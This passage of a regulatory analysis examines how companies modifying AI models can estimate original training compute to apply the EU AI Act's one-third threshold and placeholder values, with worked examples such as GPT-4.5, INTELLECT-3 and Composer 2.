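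That range assumes that OpenAI trained the model at Goodyear, on H100s and mostly in 16-bit precision. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, the chips could have performed up to twice as many operations. The estimate also leaves out the compute OpenAI used to generate any private synthetic data elsewhere, which would count toward the total for a model of this size.

The cost is at least plausible. The middle values give 185 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $390 million at about $2.10 an hour. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. But the two estimates come from the same organisation, so their agreement is weak evidence.

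The benchmark method gives a much lower estimate. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the middle estimate and below the lowest figure in the table. The gap is within the method's known error, which can reach a factor of five, but benchmark estimates for recent models tend to be too high, so an underestimate is unusual. GPT-4.5 may have been relatively inefficient, scoring lower than its training compute would suggest. The curves are also unreliable at this scale, because few models with known compute are as large. The hardware evidence is more direct and deserves more weight, but a modifier who had found only the benchmark figure would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

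Grok 4, released in July 2025, shows how much an estimate can depend on a developer's statements. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI scaled it up. It describes the statements behind this estimate as often vague. It puts the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures agree only if the chips averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. At the usual 30–50%, the same hours would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Some 8-bit training could explain the difference, but heavy reinforcement learning would make it harder to explain because it normally lowers chip utilisation.

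### Tests against later disclosures

The best test of an indirect estimate would be to compare it with the true figure after the developer publishes it, but there seems to be no clear case of a developer doing so for a major closed model. Hold-out tests are the main substitute, but they use models whose developers published their compute, and those models may differ systematically from closed ones.

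A few partial disclosures allow rough checks. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. That fits Amodei's remark, but the remark is so loose that an estimate half as large would fit too.

GPT-4 allows a slightly more precise check. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The start-up Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Inflection-2.5 was the better model, so Epoch AI assumes it took at least as much compute as Inflection-2. If so, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures are close for an estimate of this kind, but the check relies on Inflection knowing a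 figure that OpenAI had not published.

Using press reports and its own model estimates, Epoch AI first estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. MiniMax and Z.ai then disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave Denain and Wu firmer evidence for checking whether the pattern held elsewhere. It broadly did, but the pattern concerns budgets, and the disclosures did not reveal the compute of any single model.

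### Models with no estimate

Many important models have no published compute estimate, even a speculative one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has no known or estimated compute figure for 26 of the 70 notable base models from 2023.

The gap is also large among the biggest models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models. Eight have no compute estimate: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Only nine of the other 25 have a high-precision estimate. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it.

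No equally complete count exists for the models of 2026, and the situation has probably worsened. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release, even though it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Later models may well have used more compute without outsiders having enough evidence to show it. Leading models now routinely undergo reasoning training, which rules out the benchmark method, so a modifier of a recent closed model will often have to use hardware evidence or the developer's own remarks.

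## The placeholder values and when they apply

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission's Guidelines replace the one-third calculation with a fixed threshold. Paragraph 64 sets this placeholder at a third of the compute threshold for the original model's class.

| Class of original model | Class threshold (FLOP) | Placeholder (FLOP) | Tokens to reach it with a 70-billion-parameter model | Approximate cost |
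|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion | $4.7 million |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | $47,000 |

The token counts assume full fine-tuning, and the costs assume Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of peak speed.

Ordinary fine-tuning stays well below both values. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eightieth of the lower placeholder. But a company can cross that placeholder with less than $50,000 of computing.

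### How strict the placeholders are

Using a placeholder means assuming that the original developer used only the threshold amount of compute for the model's class. Most developers used more, so the placeholder is usually lower than a third of the true figure. Dividing the original model's training compute by its class threshold shows how many times lower. The table lists this ratio for five models from earlier sections, as if their modifiers had no usable compute figure.

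| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | True third | Placeholder | True third ÷ placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 (middle estimate) | 2.6 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 26 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 |

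For an ordinary model just below 10^25 FLOP, the placeholder is about 100 times stricter than one-third of the model's actual training compute. For systemic-risk models, the gap has no upper limit and widens as developers use more compute.

The Commission does not explain why it chose the class threshold instead of a typical value for the class. Because of this choice, a modifier usually benefits from finding the real figure, so it has a reason to ask the original provider for it. But the provider decides whether to disclose the figure, and the modifier bears the consequences of a refusal.

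The placeholders also bring back the unequal treatment that the relative threshold was meant to avoid. A modifier reaches the lower placeholder after training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 690 billion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on only about 79 billion.

The Commission's reasons for the one-third rule also don't carry over well to the placeholder. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change the model significantly. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the placeholder is only 0.7% of the original compute. A modifier slightly above it would have a good argument that the model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk had barely changed. The underlying test is whether these changed significantly, and the compute criterion is only indicative.

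In a few cases the placeholder is more lenient than a third of the original model's actual training compute. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its developer used less than 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 1.3 × 10^24, but the placeholder is still 3.3 × 10^24. A company could then modify the model using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half the original compute, and stay below the placeholder.

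The placeholder can also exceed the true third at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Under paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, a model trained with less compute than this can exceptionally count as general-purpose because of its abilities. If such a model was trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the placeholder is twice the true third.

A successful appeal against systemic-risk status moves a model to the lower placeholder. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and if the Commission agrees, the model leaves the systemic-risk class. If the provider used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, a modifier would reach the lower placeholder with 1/200 of the compute needed to reach the true third.

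### The April 2025 proposal

The placeholders remain from an earlier plan to use fixed thresholds for every modification. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed that a modifier become a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. It proposed a threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the stricter duties that come with a systemic-risk model. These values were a third of the class thresholds, which the draft put at 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. Under this plan, a modifier would have needed to know only the original model's class, not its compute.

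The lower threshold would have covered a lot of routine work. A company fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would have reached it after about 8 billion tokens, for less than $5,000. If the original developer trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, the final one-third rule allows 5 trillion, more than 600 times as many.

In the final Guidelines, the Commission adopted the relative threshold and kept fixed values only as a fallback. It also raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which raised the lower fixed value tenfold. The AI Office had based the 10^22 threshold on four models whose compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final annex omits the two with the least compute and adds six others.

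The Commission also dropped a test based on total compute. Under the draft, a company that modified an ordinary model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original and modification compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The test would have applied only if the modifier knew the original figure or could "reasonably be expected to know" it. Under paragraph 64, a modifier without the figure usually faces a stricter threshold instead.

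The total still matters if the test is dropped. Suppose a company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to an ordinary model trained with 8 × 10^24. It has used more than a third of the original compute, so it meets the criterion for becoming a provider. The new model's cumulative compute includes the original training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act's own presumption of systemic risk would seem to apply.

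### Common misreadings

This history may explain why some summaries present the fixed values as the general rule. Such a summary would have correctly described the proposal in spring 2025, but the final Guidelines use the fixed values only when the modifier has neither a figure nor an estimate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the one-third rule without mentioning the placeholders.

A company that uses a placeholder when it could estimate the original model's compute may wrongly conclude that it is a provider. For example, modifying DeepSeek-V3 with 10^23 FLOP would use three times the lower placeholder, but less than 3% of the original compute. DeepSeek has published enough to calculate the original compute, so the placeholder does not apply.

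Other summaries leave out the one-third factor and give the fallback thresholds as 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, which are the figures that determine a model's class. A modifier that used them would set its thresholds three times too high. For example, it would treat a modification of 5 × 10^22 FLOP as safely below the threshold for an ordinary model, when it is 50% above the placeholder.

### When a modifier "cannot estimate"

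Paragraph 64 sets two conditions, and the one about knowledge is easier to interpret. The phrase "cannot be expected to know" suggests an objective standard, much like the wording in the consultation. A company could hardly rely on not knowing the figure if the developer had published it on the model's download page.

The estimation condition is harder, because paragraph 64 does not say how accurate an estimate must be. It refers to Annexes A.1 and A.2, the latter of which contains the only general accuracy standard in the Guidelines. Under paragraph 123, a provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If it reports 10^25 FLOP, the true figure should be between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The consultation had been stricter in one respect, accepting approximations that changed the result by less than 5%.

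Modifiers with the inputs for either of the two standard formulas can often meet the 30% standard. For DeepSeek-V3, parameters and tokens alone give a figure only 11% too low. An estimate from chip-hours depends on the assumed utilisation. If the modifier assumes 40% and the true value is between 30% and 50%, the true compute is within 25% of the estimate. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the error could be as large as 50% of the estimate.

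Indirect estimates rarely come close to this standard. Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows for an error by a factor of three, and its benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Paragraph 64 can be read in at least three ways, which differ on whether such an estimate rules out the placeholder.

One reading is that a modifier "cannot estimate" the figure unless it can get within 30%. The reference to Annex A.2 supports this. This reading also gives the placeholder a clear purpose, because almost anyone can make a rough guess, and if every guess counted, hardly any modifier would qualify to use the placeholder. But the European Commission wrote the margin for providers estimating their own models, and explains it as an allowance for the difficulty of doing so, for instance before training is complete. That margin does not necessarily define when an outsider is unable to estimate.

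On another reading, any reasoned estimate, even a rough one, rules out the placeholder. This fits the ordinary meaning of "cannot" and the placeholder's role as a last resort. A rough estimate is also usually more informative about the original model than a class threshold. But a modifier would have an incentive to choose the highest defensible estimate, because a higher estimate raises its threshold. For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives a threshold of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the hardware evidence gives 8.5 × 10^25.

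A compromise would be to accept an estimate if it is precise enough to decide the case. A wide range would be acceptable if the modification were below a third of the original compute at every plausible value. If the outcome depended on which value in the range was correct, the modifier would use the placeholder. This approach makes practical sense, but nothing in the Guidelines expressly supports it.

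If a company had licensed GPT-4.5's weights and had only the hardware evidence from the previous section, the threshold would be 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with an 80% range from 4.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. The table compares two possible modifications to show how much the choice matters.

| Accuracy needed to rule out the placeholder | Modification of 10^25 FLOP | Modification of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
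| Within 30% | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |
| Any reasoned estimate | Below | Below |
| Enough to decide the case | Below | Above the threshold |

On the 30% reading, the company has to use the placeholder threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and both modifications exceed it. If any reasoned estimate is acceptable, both are below the middle estimate of the threshold, 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. On the compromise reading, the evidence is enough to show that the smaller modification is below the threshold, but not to decide the larger one, because 5 × 10^25 FLOP is inside the range of possible thresholds.

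A related problem arises when a modifier can calculate a minimum for the original compute but not an estimate. Suppose an ordinary open-weight model has 100 billion active parameters and its public summary puts the training data above 10 trillion tokens. If the developer used all the data at least once, the original compute was at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of it is at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A modification of 10^24 FLOP is therefore below the one-third threshold. Yet a literal reading of paragraph 64 could still require the modifier to use the placeholder of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because a minimum is not an estimate. It would be odd to treat the modifier as a provider for exceeding the placeholder when the available evidence shows that it does not meet the main criterion.

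The text does not settle any of this. A modifier does not need to choose a reading if its compute is below both the placeholder and a third of its lowest plausible estimate for the original model. If its compute is above the placeholder but below a third of its estimate, it takes a legal risk by relying on that estimate. Under the Guidelines, providers are expected to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties, and a modifier in this position should do the same.

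### Finding out the original model's class

The placeholder for a systemic-risk model is 100 times the one for an ordinary model, so the modifier needs to know which class the original model belongs to. A modification that uses 10^24 FLOP is 30% of the higher placeholder but 30 times the lower one.

Models on either side of the jump can have used similar amounts of compute. If one developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another used 1.1 × 10^25, the true thirds are 3 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24. The placeholder is close to the true third for the second model but 90 times too low for the first. A company can therefore put more compute into modifying a systemic-risk model than an ordinary one before it becomes a provider, though it faces much heavier duties if it crosses the threshold.

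A modifier uses the placeholder because it can't estimate the original compute, but to choose the right placeholder it may have to judge whether that compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A rough estimate is often enough for this, but not always. For Mistral Large 3, the reported chip count and a typical run length give an estimate between 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could not tell from that range alone whether its placeholder was 3.3 × 10^22 or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

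An official list would solve most of this problem. Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information, but it sets no deadline for the first version. The European Commission's *Article 52* page links to the Guidelines but not to a list. A limited search of official sources in early December 2026 also found none, though one may exist.

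Even with a list of systemic-risk models, a modifier could not assume that an unlisted model is outside that class. A model belongs to the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whether or not its provider has notified the Commission. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model later, and the provider's duties still run from the date the model first had those capabilities.

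The simplest alternative is to ask the original provider whether it has notified the Commission about the model. The answer reveals much less than the compute figure, so a provider that refuses to disclose the figure may still give it. Providers should know the answer by now. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

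A provider's public conduct can also indicate whether it considers its model a systemic-risk model. For example, the open-source exemption excludes such models, so a provider that relies on it is treating its model as not posing systemic risk. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is also useful, but some of its entries are speculative, and it does not bind the Commission.

If the original model's class remains uncertain, the lower placeholder is the cautious choice for deciding whether the modifier is a provider, but it is not a safe guide to which duties apply. A company planning to use more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP also has to consider that the original may be a systemic-risk model, in which case the company would also have to notify the Commission.

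### If the class thresholds change

Paragraph 64 defines the placeholders as a third of whatever the class thresholds "currently" are, so they change when those thresholds do. The Commission set the 10^23 threshold in the Guidelines and can change it by amending them. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, but the Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Its *General FAQ* says that the Commission must do so when technological developments require it.

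Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the 10^25 threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on the subject that September.

The Commission has not announced a new threshold since. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the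 threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page confirms that the Commission can change the threshold but mentions no plan to do so. The working threshold is therefore still 10^25 FLOP, and the higher placeholder 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A higher threshold would not help every modifier. The table shows how the placeholder values would change if the Commission raised it to, say, 10^26 FLOP and compute alone determined a model's class.

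| Original model's training compute | Placeholder now (FLOP) | Placeholder with a 10^26 threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

Models in the middle row would leave the systemic-risk class, so their placeholder would fall to a hundredth of its present value. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true third is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The placeholder is now a fifth of that and would become one five-hundredth. This lower threshold could make more of the model's modifiers providers, but they would have only the lighter duties of Article 53. Modifiers of the largest models would benefit because their placeholder would rise tenfold.

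## How estimation error changes whether a modifier crosses the threshold

Even good figures can leave a modifier unsure whether it has crossed the threshold. Suppose its figures for its own compute and the original model's compute are both accurate within 30%, the margin the European Commission allows providers in paragraph 123 of the Guidelines. Let r be the estimated ratio of modification compute to original compute. The errors distort r most when they run in opposite directions:

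- The true ratio can be as high as 1.3r / 0.7, or 1.86r. The modifier is certainly below one third only if r is less than 0.18.
- The true ratio can be as low as 0.7r / 1.3, or 0.54r. The modifier is certainly above one third only if r is more than 0.62.

If the estimated ratio of the modifier's compute to the original model's training compute is between 0.18 and 0.62, the true ratio could be above or below one-third. If the modifier has logged its own compute exactly, the uncertain range narrows to between 0.23 and 0.43.

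The two errors are unlikely to reach their limits in opposite directions at the same time. If they are independent and each stays within a factor of 1.3 nine times out of ten, the chance that the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold exceeds 5% only for ratios between about 0.23 and 0.48.

Errors that change the compute estimates for the modification and the original model by the same factor cancel. If a company assumes 40% utilisation for both training runs and both achieved 30%, both estimates are a third too high but their ratio is still right. Errors may not cancel when the two estimates use different methods. For DeepSeek-V3, the simple architecture formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware formula with 50% utilisation gives 4.7 × 10^24. A modification of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 39% of the first figure, which is above the one-third threshold, but 28% of the second, which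 is below it.

### A systemic-risk model estimated at 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Outside estimates of a closed model's training compute are rarely within 30% of the true value. Suppose an analyst estimates that a systemic-risk model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company that has licensed the weights modifies it using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of the estimate is 10^25 FLOP, so the company has used half the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. But the placeholder threshold for a systemic-risk model is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company has used 1.5 times that. The company is therefore over the threshold if the placeholder is used and under it if the estimate is used, as it would be for any modification between 3.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

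The estimated ratio of modification compute to original compute is 0.17, just below the range where errors of up to 30% in both figures could change the result. At worst, the modification took 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a third of the original compute is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company is still below the threshold. A compute figure from the original provider would settle the case.

With only an outside estimate, the company has to consider that the original may have taken much less compute. It has crossed the true threshold if the original took less than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the estimate. Compute estimates are products of several uncertain inputs, so a log-normal distribution is a reasonable model of the error. Under this distribution, the true value is as likely to be three times higher than the estimate as three times lower. If the 90% range extends by a factor of k in each direction, the chance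 that the company has crossed is:

P = Φ(−1.645 × ln 2 / ln k)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in each tail. For k = 3, the expression in brackets is −1.04, which gives a chance of about 15%. The chance rises to 31% for k = 10 and 37% for k = 31. Epoch AI's three confidence grades are based on these three values of k.

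For other modifications, the 2 in the formula becomes the estimated threshold divided by the modification compute. The table gives the chance that the modifier has crossed the true threshold when the original model's training compute is estimated at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Modification (FLOP) | Share of estimated original | Error factor of 3 | Error factor of 10 | Error factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
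| 10^24 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 × 10^24 | 7% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 11% | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 × 10^24 | 17% | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 27% | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| 10^25 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 67% | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 100% | 95% | 78% | 70% |

A company that wants at most a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold can divide its estimate of the threshold by the error factor. Here that gives a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, 10^24 or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on the grade. The lowest limit, for the least certain grade, is only about 1% of the estimated original compute.

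These chances fall if the company knows from other evidence that the original took more than 10^25 FLOP, for instance because the provider says it notified the Commission on that ground. The company can then rule out values below 10^25 FLOP, and the chance that a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP has crossed the threshold is 10%, 12% and 10% for the three grades. A modification below 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP cannot have crossed it, because the placeholder is the lowest threshold a model above 10^25 FLOP can have.

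This adjustment requires evidence about the class that is separate from the compute estimate. Otherwise, the company is counting the same evidence twice. The adjustment also fails for models that the Commission designated despite lower compute. Removing the low values also raises the median, from 3 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP with an error factor of 31, so part of the reassuring result comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

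A consistent bias can matter as much as the width of the range. The table assumes that estimates are too high as often as too low, but benchmark-based estimates tend to be too high for recent models. If the typical true value is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the error factor is still 3, the chance that a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP has crossed the threshold rises from 15% to 33%. Small errors in the modifier's own logs matter far less, since adding a 30% error there raises the original 15% to only about 16%.

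### Errors that hide or invent a crossing

A modifier that overestimates the original model's compute can miss that it has crossed the threshold. If the model in the example really took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the company has crossed it without knowing. If the company instead estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but the model really took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it will wrongly conclude that it is a provider. A modifier can also miss a crossing by undercounting its own training compute, or wrongly conclude that it has crossed by overcounting it.

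A company that wrongly concludes it has crossed the threshold pays for evaluations and paperwork that the Act doesn't require, but one that misses a crossing puts a model on the market without meeting a provider's duties and risks a fine. This is a reason to lean towards a low estimate of the original model's training compute when the evidence is weak.

Misjudging the original model's class changes the placeholder by a factor of 100. The mistake matters less for a company with a usable compute estimate, because the one-third calculation doesn't use the class thresholds. But the class still determines which definition of training compute applies and how heavy the duties are.

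When a model's training compute is near 10^25 FLOP, overestimating it can make both the one-third threshold and the placeholder too high. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but an analyst estimates 1.2 × 10^25 and concludes that it is a systemic-risk model. A modification of 3 × 10^24 FLOP then appears to fall below the threshold, whether the analyst uses a third of the estimate (4 × 10^24) or the placeholder for systemic-risk models (3.3 × 10^24). But it exceeds a third of the true compute (2.7 × 10^24) and is 90 times the placeholder for the model's actual class (3.3 × 10^22). Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that a modification is below the threshold when both depend on the same estimate.

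### Choosing the route with the lighter result

The modifier makes the estimate and also has a stake in the result. In the example, it would prefer the estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP to the placeholder. For a model that the Commission designated despite low compute, the placeholder can be more lenient, so the modifier would prefer to say that no estimate is possible. The Guidelines don't let the modifier choose whichever it prefers, but "cannot estimate" is vague enough that it could argue for either.

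The company can also choose among estimates. Suppose three analysts independently estimate the original model's compute, each with a 90% range of a factor of 3 in either direction, and the company uses the highest estimate. Even if none of the analysts is biased, the highest estimate will typically be about 1.7 times the true value, or about 3.1 times if the error factor is 10. In the example, that would raise the apparent threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^25 or 3.1 × 10^25.

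Providers may count or ignore recomputed activations, so a modifier could also lower its ratio by including them in the original model's compute but not in its own. This could reduce a ratio of 0.40 to 0.30, below the one-third threshold. The Guidelines don't expressly forbid this, but counting the same work differently for the two figures would be hard to defend.

A modifier might also train in stages. If it uses a fifth of the original model's training compute on one release and another fifth on improving that release, each stage is below the one-third threshold, but the total of two fifths is above it. The Guidelines refer to "the modification" and give no rule for successive stages. Adding the compute from both stages makes more sense, because the final model contains the effects of both.

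Some companies have a commercial reason to stress how much they changed a model. A developer accused of repackaging another company's model may want to show that it supplied most of the compute, and doing so may reveal that it has crossed the threshold.

### Documenting and notifying the estimate

The European Commission tries to limit these choices mainly through documentation. Under paragraph 123, providers should record their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

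A useful record for the example would give 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the original, with a 90% range of 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 if the estimate has the best confidence grade. It would also give 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the modification and a ratio of 0.17, with a range of 0.06 to 0.50. That range includes one third, so readers can see that the estimate doesn't establish whether the modification crosses the threshold. The record should also include rejected estimates, evidence of the original's class, and any request to the original provider for the figure.

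Under paragraph 32, a modifier that has to notify the Commission gives the triggering compute to two significant figures and explains its method. This format suits a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP better than the one-third rule, under which a modifier would have to give both its own compute and the original model's to show that it had crossed the threshold. If the original model's compute is an outside estimate, giving it to two significant figures also implies far more precision than the estimate has.

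A company that concludes it is below the threshold has nothing to file, because paragraph 123 is addressed to providers and the company does not consider itself one. This is a weakness because the Commission is least likely to see the estimates that companies have most reason to inflate. A careful modifier will keep the same record anyway, since it may later need to explain why it did not comply with a provider's duties.

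New information can also show that an honest estimate was wrong. Suppose that a year after the modified model's release, the original provider publishes a figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The modifier now knows that it crossed the threshold, and the two-week notification period would seem to start then at the latest. A late notification doesn't postpone a provider's other duties. The Guidelines don't say whether a reasonable estimate protects a modifier for the period before it learned the true figure.

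Companies also have to update the estimate as their plans change. Under paragraph 31, developers should estimate compute before a large pre-training run and, if they expect to stay below 10^25 FLOP, keep monitoring it. The same practice makes sense for modifiers, because a company that planned to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then doubles its reinforcement learning can cross the threshold without starting a new project.

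### Tülu 405B

Some modifications are so small that no realistic estimation error could change whether they cross the one-third threshold. AllenAI made Tülu 405B by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The stage that used pairs of better and worse answers took about 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute, according to Erben and colleagues' figures.

That stage would reach the threshold only if the estimate for Llama were about 27,000 times too high. Even Epoch AI's least certain grade allows for an error of only a factor of 31 in either direction. Tülu also went through other training stages, but together they would have had to use many thousands of times as much compute as this one to bring the total to the threshold.

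### INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-3 is much closer to the threshold. The start-up Prime Intellect built it by applying supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active.

The original's compute is fairly easy to estimate. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Z.ai as saying it trained GLM-4.5 on 15 trillion tokens of general text and then 7 trillion of code and reasoning. If the smaller Air version was trained on the same data, 6PD gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 5.3 × 10^23.

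The main uncertainty here is how much compute the modification used. Prime Intellect says it ran both training stages and multiple ablations (experiments that change one part of the method) on 512 Nvidia H200 chips over two months. Running at their peak 16-bit speed for 60 days, those chips would perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the total at different rates of utilisation.

| Average utilisation | Computation on the cluster (FLOP) | Share of original compute |
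|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8% |
| 10% | 2.6 × 10^23 | 17% |
| 20% | 5.3 × 10^23 | 33% |
| 30% | 7.9 × 10^23 | 50% |

The modification reaches the threshold at about 20% utilisation, the top of the 5–20% range that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning. The supervised stage may have run closer to the 15–35% they give for pre-training, which would raise average utilisation.

Several corrections lower the share. The ablations probably don't count, and Z.ai trained the original model further after the 22 trillion tokens. The strict reading of the narrow definition would also exclude the compute used to generate practice answers. Senghaas and colleagues ran generation and training on separate sets of chips, so Prime Intellect should be able to calculate the total under either reading.

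INTELLECT-3 is therefore probably below the threshold, but the published figures don't prove it. The placeholder threshold for an ordinary model is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the cluster would have exceeded at just 1.3% utilisation. Prime Intellect's status could depend on using the available estimate of GLM-4.5-Air's compute instead of the placeholder.

### Composer 2

Cursor, an AI coding tool since renamed Grok Build, released the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2.

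The model's origin is well established. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base, and Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Moonshot congratulates Cursor and describes an authorised commercial partnership. The compute share is less certain because it rests on Robinson's statement. The technical report's main text describes continued pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, but gives no total for tokens or FLOP.

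If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor added three times the original compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold. A modifier reaches that threshold when it contributes 25% of the total, and Cursor would have contributed about 75%. Robinson's figure is rounded, but even if the base's share were 30%, Cursor would have added 2.3 times the original compute.

News reports differ on what the quarter refers to. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* and eWeek describe it as a share of total compute, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a share of the pre-training. Cursor would be far above the threshold either way.

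Total compute is the more plausible meaning, given how much data Moonshot used. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for the earlier model, which has 32 billion active parameters. *Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot, 2026) reports further training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, and another 700 billion of longer texts and videos. If Cursor's continued pre-training alone had taken three times as much compute as all of this training, it would have needed roughly 94 trillion tokens at the same compute per token.

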